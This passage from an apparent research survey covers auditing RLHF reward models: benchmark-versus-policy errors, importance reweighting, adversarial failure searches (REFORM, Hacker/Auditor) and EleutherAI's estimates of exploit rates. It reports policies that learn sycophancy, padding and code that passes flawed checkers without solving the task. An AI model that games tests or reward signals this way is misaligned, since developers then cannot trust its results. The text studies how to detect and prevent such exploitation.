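The last stage repeats the audit with a policy of a different lineage. If the reward model overrates the same kind of answer from both policies, the scoring error doesn't depend on one policy's style, and its frequency in each policy's outputs shows how exposed that policy is. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a bias correction can't be judged from fixed test responses alone, and they recommend using at least two reference policies, with best-of-n or policy training for each. Testing a single policy would have been misleading for the InternLM2 reward model, which helped some policies and harmed others.

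### How errors differ between benchmark and policy responses

An audit is worth doing only if it finds errors that a benchmark would miss or misjudge. The direct test is to label both benchmark responses and the policy's own outputs, then compare the same reward model's errors on each. Agnihotri and Kapoor come close to this. They grouped solutions by their estimated probability of being correct and measured calibration error, the average gap between that estimate and the share of solutions in each group that were correct.

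| Reward model | Calibration error, four other models' solutions | Calibration error, the policy's 25,600 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Their company's judge | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| Comparison judge with the same base model | 0.062 | 0.141 |

The two judges appear similarly accurate on other models' solutions, but on the policy's solutions the second judge's error is about twice the first's. The lower error figures make both judges look more accurate than they are, because the researchers had tuned the judges on those same solutions.

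By contrast, the probability that their company's judge scored a random correct math solution above a random incorrect one was higher on the policy's solutions (0.956) than on other models' (0.877). This measure pools all problems, so a judge can do well on it partly by recognizing which problems are hard. Training, however, compares solutions to the same problem. When only one of the policy's eight solutions was correct, the judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

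On hard problems, the judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong solutions throughout training, but there is no sign that the policy learned to exploit this error.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, provide evidence from outside mathematics. They compared the majority vote of several small language models, acting as judges, with the preference labels in RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. In one of the methods they tested, they measured the judges' average error on some models' responses and subtracted it from the judges' verdicts on a new model. This works only if the average error is the same on both sets of responses. In four tests, the corrected win rates were still wrong by 10 to 12 percentage points, so the judges' average error changed by about that much when the responses came from a different source. The new models had not been trained against these judges, so the result does not show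 how the error changes when a model learns to exploit it.

Razin and colleagues likewise found that reward models disagreed with the gold model more often on the policies' pairs than on UltraFeedback pairs. But all three studies report averages, and none sorts the errors on both benchmark pairs and policy outputs by kind, so they don't establish how many of the errors on a policy's outputs a benchmark would have shown. Raychev and colleagues describe agreement on fixed pairs and on a policy's changing pairs as different measurements, but measured only the first. Their judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs than judges that answered directly, but trained worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Labels on the policies' own stories might have explained why.

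*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar gap for judges trained on solutions from a weaker model, a stronger model or the policy itself. Each judge improved on held-out solutions from its own training source, but the judges trained on other models' solutions did not improve results on the final task. A developer who tested each judge only on solutions from its training source would have approved all of them.

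### Reweighting existing pairs

A cheaper substitute for new labels is to count existing pairs in proportion to how likely the policy is to write them. If a model $\mu$ wrote pair $i$, with responses $y_i$ and $y_i'$ to prompt $x_i$, the pair's importance weight for policy $\pi$ is

$$w_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)\,\pi(y_i'\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)\,\mu(y_i'\mid x_i)}.$$

The weighted accuracy is the total weight of the correctly ranked pairs divided by the total weight of all pairs. With enough pairs, it approaches the reward model's accuracy on pairs written by the policy $\pi$, provided that $\mu$ can write everything $\pi$ can. To compute the weights, the developer needs the probabilities that $\mu$ gave to its responses. These are usually unavailable for commercial models and don't exist for human writers, so the developer can't use this method on much of a benchmark such as RewardBench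 2.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama use the same weights to retrain a reward model. They first train it on about 278,000 pairs from the initial policy, labeled by a gold model. After the policy has generated 100,000 training samples, they weight the original pairs for the current policy, retrain the reward model on them, and resume training the policy. From then on, the KL penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response.

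| Policy | Task | Ordinary training | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B | Short chat requests | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Short chat requests | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method needs no new labels, and for Pythia 1B it lengthened training by only 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes. The gain also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model.

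It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights. In a single run with Pythia 1B, changing only the KL reference raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The new reference therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining four points are not much larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs, which was 2.7 points.

The weights were also almost equal. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratios at 10, then flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. This turns the cap into 1.002, so no pair can gain more than about 0.2% in weight. A pair that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times less likely to write than the initial policy keeps about 90% of its weight. (The per-token averaging in Shang and colleagues' probability-weighted accuracy has a similar effect.) The retrained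 reward model therefore learned from nearly the same data as the original. Their ablation doesn't include retraining with equal weights, which would show whether the weights matter. Without flattening, the weights did make the reward model more accurate on the current policy's outputs, but only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions.

### Why reweighting runs out of data

Flattening is necessary because raw weights soon concentrate on a handful of pairs. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted pairs would give an equally precise average:

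$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 990 of 1,000 pairs have weight 0.1 and the other 10 have weight 50, the weights add up to 599 and their squares to about 25,010, so the effective sample size is $n_{\mathrm{eff}}=599^2/25{,}010$, or about 14. The ten heavy pairs have 83% of the total weight, and a single mistake on one of them lowers the weighted accuracy by more than 8 points. If the reward model is 80% accurate, the margin of error is about 21 points, compared with 2.5 for 1,000 equally weighted pairs. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes another measure, which divides the number of samples by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalized weights and equal weights. It gives about 33 for the same pairs, which is also far below 1,000.

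Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, accurate estimation takes about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the source distribution that supplied the data. A pair contains two responses, so its divergence is twice that of a single response. About 40 pairs are enough to begin with for a policy as far from the source as best-of-16. Best-of-256 requires about 9,000 pairs, and a policy with a divergence of 10 nats per response requires about 485 million.

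These figures are thresholds, and a precise estimate can need far more data. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the result with its exact error bound, whose first term falls to 10% only when the sample is 10,000 times the threshold. The bound may be pessimistic, but some of Ackermann and colleagues' policies moved tens of nats from the initial policy, and at that distance even the threshold sample is too large to collect.

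For one rare kind of output, the relevant divergence in the theorem is between the source and only the policy's outputs of that kind. Suppose the source writes this kind with probability $q$, and the policy writes it in the same way but more often. The divergence is then $\log(1/q)$, so the developer needs about $1/q$ responses from the source, regardless of how often the policy writes that kind. If fabrications make up 5% of a policy's responses but only 0.01% of existing responses, the developer needs on the order of 10,000 existing responses to expect one fabrication to reweight.

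Reweighting the pairs cannot account for an output that is absent from them. Any finite set of pairs leaves out nearly all possible responses, so this problem remains in practice even though, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, language models avoid it in theory by giving every response some probability. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction* (Jain, Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) estimates a reward model's error under a new policy with only a few possible actions. It assumes that the source policy takes every action with at least some fixed probability, which is reasonable for a choice among five treatments but not for text.

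Xiang and colleagues tested plain importance weighting on the same data as before. They estimated the weights with a classifier because they lacked the models' token probabilities. The resulting estimates of a new model's win rate were off by 26 to 41 percentage points, much worse than assuming that the judges' error never changes. Their own method gives more weight to labeled responses that are closer in meaning to the new model's responses, then uses these weights to estimate the judges' error on the new model. Its win rate estimates were off by 1 to 9 points, although the results on RewardBench 2 varied widely between repetitions.

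The method assumes that similar responses have similar scoring errors. This is often true, but in the Schrödinger's cat example, changing one word made a correct answer false and left its score almost the same. The two texts are nearly identical in meaning by most automatic measures, but only the false one is overrated. A policy that exploits such an error would be hard to catch by comparing its outputs with old ones.

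### Labeling costs and expiry

The audit in the table above takes 3,000 labels for one policy if the developer skips best-of-4. Labeling random and best-of-16 responses after a short training run adds 2,000, and a second policy doubles the total to 10,000. At five minutes per label, the labeling takes more than 800 hours. Some questions need far fewer labels. On programming answers from other models, for example, Agnihotri and Kapoor reduced their judge's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090 with only 100 new labels. A hundred labels can correct a general tendency to score too high or too low, but they won't reveal a fault that occurs 0.01% of the time. Finding such a fault may take less work with a directed search than with random sampling.

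Labelers also make mistakes, which can easily hide rare reward model errors. Suppose the reward model scores 1% of responses wrongly, and labelers misjudge 5% of its correct scores and 5% of its incorrect ones. The audit will show an error rate of 5.9%, but only about one in six of those errors will be real. Labeling flagged responses a second time helps if the labelers' mistakes are random, but not if a response misleads everyone who reads it.

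High-scoring responses to difficult prompts are the most likely to contain errors that a labeler misses. Agnihotri and Kapoor had a judge estimate how likely other models' answers were to be correct. Of the answers it rated above 90%, 87% to 94% were correct in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only about 75% were correct in programming and graduate-level science. They explain that a judge that reads code without running it can't notice a failure on a hidden test. A human labeler who only reads the code has the same disadvantage.

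A language model is a cheaper labeler, but like a gold model it can share the reward model's errors. If it accepts 80% of the fabrications that the reward model overrates, the audit will measure a 5% rate of such fabrications as 1%. *RLAnything* takes a majority vote over repeated verdicts from a stronger model, which reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with a different judge as ground truth, the results were inconclusive overall.

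Labels are more trustworthy when the labeler has information that the reward model lacks, such as a reference answer, a program's output or the text of a cited source. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that a judge given the reference answer was 10% more accurate than one of the same size without it. People should still check a random sample of the judge's labels, including some where the judge and the reward model agree, because both may be wrong.

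Even accurate results become outdated as training changes the policy. Reweighting is more useful here than with benchmark pairs, because the developer has the policy's probabilities at both checkpoints and the policy may have changed only a little. By the KL-based measure of effective sample size, 1,000 labeled responses are equivalent to about 100 after the policy has moved 2.3 nats, and to about 18 after 4 nats. The developer can track the effective sample size during training and collect new labels when it gets too low.

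The labels also can't be reused to audit the reward model once the developer has used them to improve it. In the setting that Jain and colleagues analyze, if the number of input variables grows in proportion to the dataset, a reward model's weighted error on its own training data need not approach its true error, even as the dataset grows. The retrained reward model therefore needs a new audit with labels it was not trained on.

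## Searching for failures, and how likely a policy is to reach them

An audit by sampling starts with the policy's responses and checks their scores. A search starts with the reward model and looks for any response that the model scores wrongly, usually by optimizing the text against the scores. Within hours, a search can find a severe error that a million samples would miss. But the search method, rather than the policy, determines which responses the developer sees, so the share of wrong scores among them can't be used to estimate how often the policy would produce such responses. Benchmark pairs have the same drawback, although their makers don't tailor them to one reward model's weaknesses.

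### Errors that ordinary training rarely reaches

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared a search directly with ordinary training. They use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scores well and another scores badly. If $R_1$ is the reward model under test and $R_2$ the second opinion, this policy maximizes

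$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_1(x,y)>T(x),$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the initial policy's responses to the prompt. The researchers standardized both scores and tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. At $\lambda=10$, a response with scores of 0.5 from $R_1$ and −3 from $R_2$ earns 30.5, while one with scores of 3 and 0 earns only 3. The search therefore favors very bad responses that still score above average, whereas ordinary training favors the highest score.

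In a test with a gold model, a response counted as a severe failure if the reward model scored it above average and the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below average. The search produced a severe failure for each of 128 test prompts. A policy trained against the same reward model for three times as long as was useful produced them for only 1.3% of prompts. Many of its responses were good apart from small quirks, such as too much formatting.

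Bukharin and colleagues then searched for failures in three public reward models with high scores on the original RewardBench. Four people judged 50 pairs per method. The table shows how often the judges agreed that the reward model had ranked a pair wrongly.

| Reward model | Search, human judges | Search, Llama 405B as judge | Overtrained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 20% |
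| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 82% | 18% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B Nemotron model overrated responses without punctuation. Failures found on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. The Llama judge missed most of the failures for only one reward model, the one built on Llama, and may share its errors.

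Correcting a reward model's errors on gibberish or unpunctuated text can help training, even though a chat policy rarely writes such text. In a further experiment, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 failures to a reward model's training data as rejected responses and retrained it. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained against the original. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so most of the benefit would not have been apparent from the benchmark.

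The severe failures may share something with the milder errors that policies exploit. But a method that adds random responses written for other prompts, without any search, also performed well, so part of the gain may come from showing the reward model a wider range of bad text. The search also misses any response that both reward models overrate, and with two rounds of repair it tripled the compute, from 224 to 672 GPU hours.

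### REFORM and failures with a known label

To show that a reward model's score is wrong, a researcher must first establish whether the response is good or bad. For this, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, rely on the policy that writes the response rather than on a second reward model. In their method, REFORM, a failure occurs when a response clearly belongs to a known class, preferred or non-preferred, but the reward model gives it a score that contradicts that class.

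To meet the condition on class, they use one policy trained on the preference data, whose responses should be good, and another trained on the same data with the labels swapped, whose responses should be bad. To meet the condition on the score, they let the reward model guide the writing one token at a time. The good policy proposes its five most probable next tokens, and the method chooses

$$\arg\min_{v}\big[r(x,y_{<i},v)-\alpha\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<i})\big],$$

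where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $v$ a candidate token. The reward term lowers the score, and the probability term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the text fluent. For the bad policy, the method instead chooses tokens that raise the score. The reward model must score unfinished responses, although it learned from complete ones, so its guidance is only approximate. Considering ten or more tokens instead of five uncovered more overrated bad responses but made the text less readable.

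Some published examples may not meet the condition on class. One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The dataset's preferred answer suggests glitter and scores 3.23, while its rejected answer suggests dirt or cat litter and scores 0.73. The search produced a long, garbled refusal that scores −3.56. REFORM counts this as a failure because the refusal is harmless, but a reader could reasonably rank it last. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check the classes, but these judges rated how harmful a response was, which is only part of its quality.

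To repair the reward model, the researchers take the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, the ones it already ranks most confidently. Earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence training. The researchers search for a failing version of each response, add these failures to the training data with the labels the method assumes, and retrain the reward model from scratch. The table gives their results for Mistral 7B reward models on two safety datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and PKU BeaverTails.

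| | Helpful-Harmless | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Original training pairs | 42,537 | 73,907 |
| Training pairs after the repair | 46,790 | 81,297 |
| Accuracy on unaltered test pairs, original | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy on unaltered test pairs, repaired | 62.7% | 67.0% |

Each dataset has 512 test pairs, so the losses in accuracy amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. The number of added pairs is 10% of the original in both cases, which is what the total would be if every selected pair yielded both an underrated good response and an overrated bad one. Since the method discards versions that don't fool the reward model, these totals are probably upper limits. Retraining from scratch was essential. Continuing to train the existing reward model on the failures alone lowered its accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.5%, close to guessing.

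Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness by having Llama 3 70B alter test responses, either by padding them or by capitalizing, repeating or misspelling harmful words. In a workshop version of the paper, they report that the repair improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average for reward models built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, although capitalization was an exception. The test favors the method, because many of the failures used for the repair also contain padding, odd capitals or misspellings.

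On BeaverTails, Gemini rated responses as somewhat less harmful when the repaired reward model was used, whether with best-of-16, PPO or DPO, and the text was about as readable as before. With PPO, the responses varied a little more in wording and a little less in meaning, while with DPO both kinds of variety fell slightly.

Pathmanathan and Huang explain why a reward model that tolerates garbled text does not produce policies that write it. They argue that as long as the base policy doesn't write such text, neither best-of-n nor training with a KL penalty will lead a policy toward it. By the same argument, ordinary training would never have reached many of the failures that REFORM repairs.

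The argument holds for best-of-16 but is too strong for training with a KL penalty. In one of their examples, a misspelled answer that helps with stealing personal data scores 6.03, and the dataset's preferred answer scores 3.38. At $\beta=0.1$, a difference of 2.66 multiplies the odds by about $3\times10^{11}$, enough for an answer that starts at one in a billion to dominate. In the simple case worked out earlier, however, this would take about 380 million units of time. The penalty alone would not prevent such an answer, and a policy avoids it because training stops early.

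### A detector trained together with the search

A search that stays closer to ordinary text should find errors that are more relevant to a policy. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one policy, the Hacker, to find such errors and a small network, the Auditor, to recognize them. The reward model itself stays fixed. The Hacker maximizes

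$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)+\lambda_A\log A(h_{x,y})\big]-\beta_H\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{Hacker}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $h_{x,y}$ is the reward model's hidden state and $A(h_{x,y})$ the Auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the response is genuine. The logarithm penalizes failures that are easy to detect, and the KL term keeps the text close to what the initial policy writes.

The Auditor needs examples of genuine and exploitative responses. The genuine ones are the preferred responses in the preference data. The exploitative ones come from the Hacker's output and are selected using $S=(1-C)\,G$. $G$ is the amount by which the response's score exceeds the preferred response's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. $C$ measures whether, in the reward model's hidden states, the response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred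 response does. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then $G=2$. The Hacker's response is probably a real improvement if $C=0.9$, which gives $S=0.2$, and likely an exploit if $C=0.1$, which gives $S=1.8$.

After this stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward $R\cdot A^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. Among responses that the reward model scored highly, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. At $\gamma=2$, a genuine response with the average score keeps 79% of its original reward, and an exploit with the average score keeps 4%. The formula requires $R$ to be positive, since multiplying a negative reward by a small positive number would raise it.

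Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and code that passes visible tests without solving the problem. They used three policies with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including two comparison runs in which they retrained the reward model on discovered failures and did not use the Auditor.

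| Measure | Initial policy | Ordinary PPO | Retrained on Bukharin-style failures | Retrained on the Hacker's failures | PPO with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Code that games the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Helpfulness was slightly lower with the Auditor than with ordinary PPO (78.6 against 79.2), while the share of programming problems solved rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. In all nine combinations of policy and scenario, retraining on failures found by the Hacker reduced exploitation more than retraining on failures found by Bukharin's method. Beigi and colleagues explain that Bukharin's method searches for disagreement between two reward models, so it overlooks biases that both learned from the same data. The Hacker's KL penalty may also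 have helped by keeping it near errors that a policy can reach, but the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

The Auditor did not train against the new policy, so that policy's lower rates of exploitation are evidence that detection carries over. But both policies start from the same initial policy and use the same reward model. Beigi and colleagues did not test whether an Auditor recognizes the failures of policies that start from a different initial policy. Using the Auditor with another reward model would be harder, because it depends on the hidden states of the reward model it trained with.

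Detection transfers unevenly between kinds of error. Within a scenario, the Auditor's AUROC for telling genuine responses from exploits was 0.79 to 0.84. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length reached 0.75 to 0.77 on the other, but transfer to or from code gaming gave only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Training the Hacker only on code gaming also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it received no reward for sycophancy.

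The Auditor's published accuracy depends on the test responses. On high-scoring responses, it misclassified 4% to 9% of each class. Error rates that low imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 in every scenario, so the reported AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 must come from different responses. In the high-scoring test, the genuine responses came from the preference data and the exploits came from a policy in training, so the Auditor could have told them apart partly by their source. It can't have relied on source entirely, or it would also have suppressed the new policy's good answers. A test on genuine and exploitative responses from one policy would show how much the source matters.

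### Estimating the probability of a found failure

None of these searches measured how likely the initial policy was to write the failures they found. That likelihood is the combined probability of all responses with the same fault, not the probability of one exact text, which can be tiny even for an ordinary response. For example, a response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$.

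Importance sampling, the reweighting method described earlier, can estimate this probability in principle. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies it to samples from a distribution in which the behavior is more common. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method that generates completions by making small edits and accepting or rejecting each one. The paper also describes how to combine samples from several distributions.

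The research group EleutherAI tested importance sampling on exploits in programming tasks. Each task has a flawed checker that accepts one kind of cheating and a secure checker that doesn't. A program counts as an exploit if it passes only the flawed checker. This test labels exploits more reliably than a second reward model could. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model, on examples of some kinds of exploit and saved checkpoints as it began to use other kinds.

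To find rare exploits, they trained a copy of the model on exploitative solutions without any reasoning. They then let the copy reason before answering, and gave the first few words of its reasoning to the model under study, which completed the rest. For $m$ attempts at a task, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, and $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities that the model and the copy give to the opening words. Suppose the copy writes a certain opening with probability 1% and the model writes it with probability 0.0001%. Each exploit that follows then counts as 0.0001 of an exploit. If one attempt in ten succeeds with such openings, the estimated rate is 0.00001.

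EleutherAI compared the estimates with the exploit rates it measured by running the model many times without these openings.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Through checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. The measured rate at the first checkpoint is based on only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but chance cannot explain an error by a factor of 100,000. The later estimates above 1, which are impossible as probabilities, show how much a few large weights can distort the average.

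Underestimates this large would mislead a developer checking whether a training run was safe. In a run with 307,200 responses, as in the runs by Wang and colleagues, the estimate for checkpoint 1 implies 0.001 exploits, so the developer could expect to see none. The measured rate implies about 89, which is enough for training to reinforce them.

The copy's openings usually lead toward deliberate exploitation, whereas the model's early exploits mostly looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of the 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. The estimate therefore misses exploits that follow openings the copy almost never writes. A search for a reward model's errors has the same limitation if it reaches a fault by a route the policy seldom takes.

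The change in the estimates over time was more informative. EleutherAI used the slope of the estimates across the earliest checkpoints to predict whether the rate for each kind of exploit would ever exceed 10%. The AUROC was 0.90 with the first two checkpoints and 1.00 with the first three. With openings from an unrelated model, it was only 0.63 and 0.82, and with openings that Claude wrote on request, the predictions were no better than chance.

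These predictions covered six positive and ten negative cases. All six positives came from the exploit-trained model, but eight of the negatives came from models that had not trained on exploits. That leaves eight cases from the exploit-trained model, and a random ordering of them would separate the positives from the two negatives perfectly one time in 28. EleutherAI also trained the model on examples instead of with reinforcement learning, where a policy has to sample an exploit before it can earn a reward for it. The researchers therefore consider the trend a promising warning signal that still needs testing in real training runs. A rising estimate is a reason to look more closely, though the policy may still be unsafe when the estimate is low.

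### Comparing benchmark, sampled and searched errors

| Source of the error | Severity | Probability under the policy | Label cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark pair | Depends on the benchmark's makers, often subtle | Unknown, possibly close to zero | None for the developer |
| Sample from the policy | Mostly mild early on, with rare severe cases | Measurable unless the fault is too rare for the sample | Thousands of labels, with new ones as the policy changes |
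| Search | Often extreme | Unknown without a separate estimate, often very low | Few or none, if the method's assumed labels are correct |

Searching for failures saves less human labeling than it seems to, because the automatic labels need checking. Bukharin and colleagues automatically label every failure they find as the worse response, but for the two Nemotron models, their human judges did not confirm about one in five of these labels. A developer who repaired those reward models without checking the labels would train on some wrong ones. Searches also replace labeling with computation. Beigi and colleagues' method takes about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

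Even an extreme overscore has little effect on training as long as the policy produces the overscored output rarely enough. A developer with a limited budget should therefore estimate how often the policy produces outputs affected by a fault before repairing it.

Measuring how often a policy produces a failure is sometimes easy, because a search reveals what to look for. If the reward model overrates responses without punctuation, a program can count them in a million unlabeled samples at every checkpoint, and it would probably detect a rate as low as three in a million. No simple program can count invented facts or sycophantic answers, so the developer needs a trained detector for these, and people have to check its labels on the policy's own responses.
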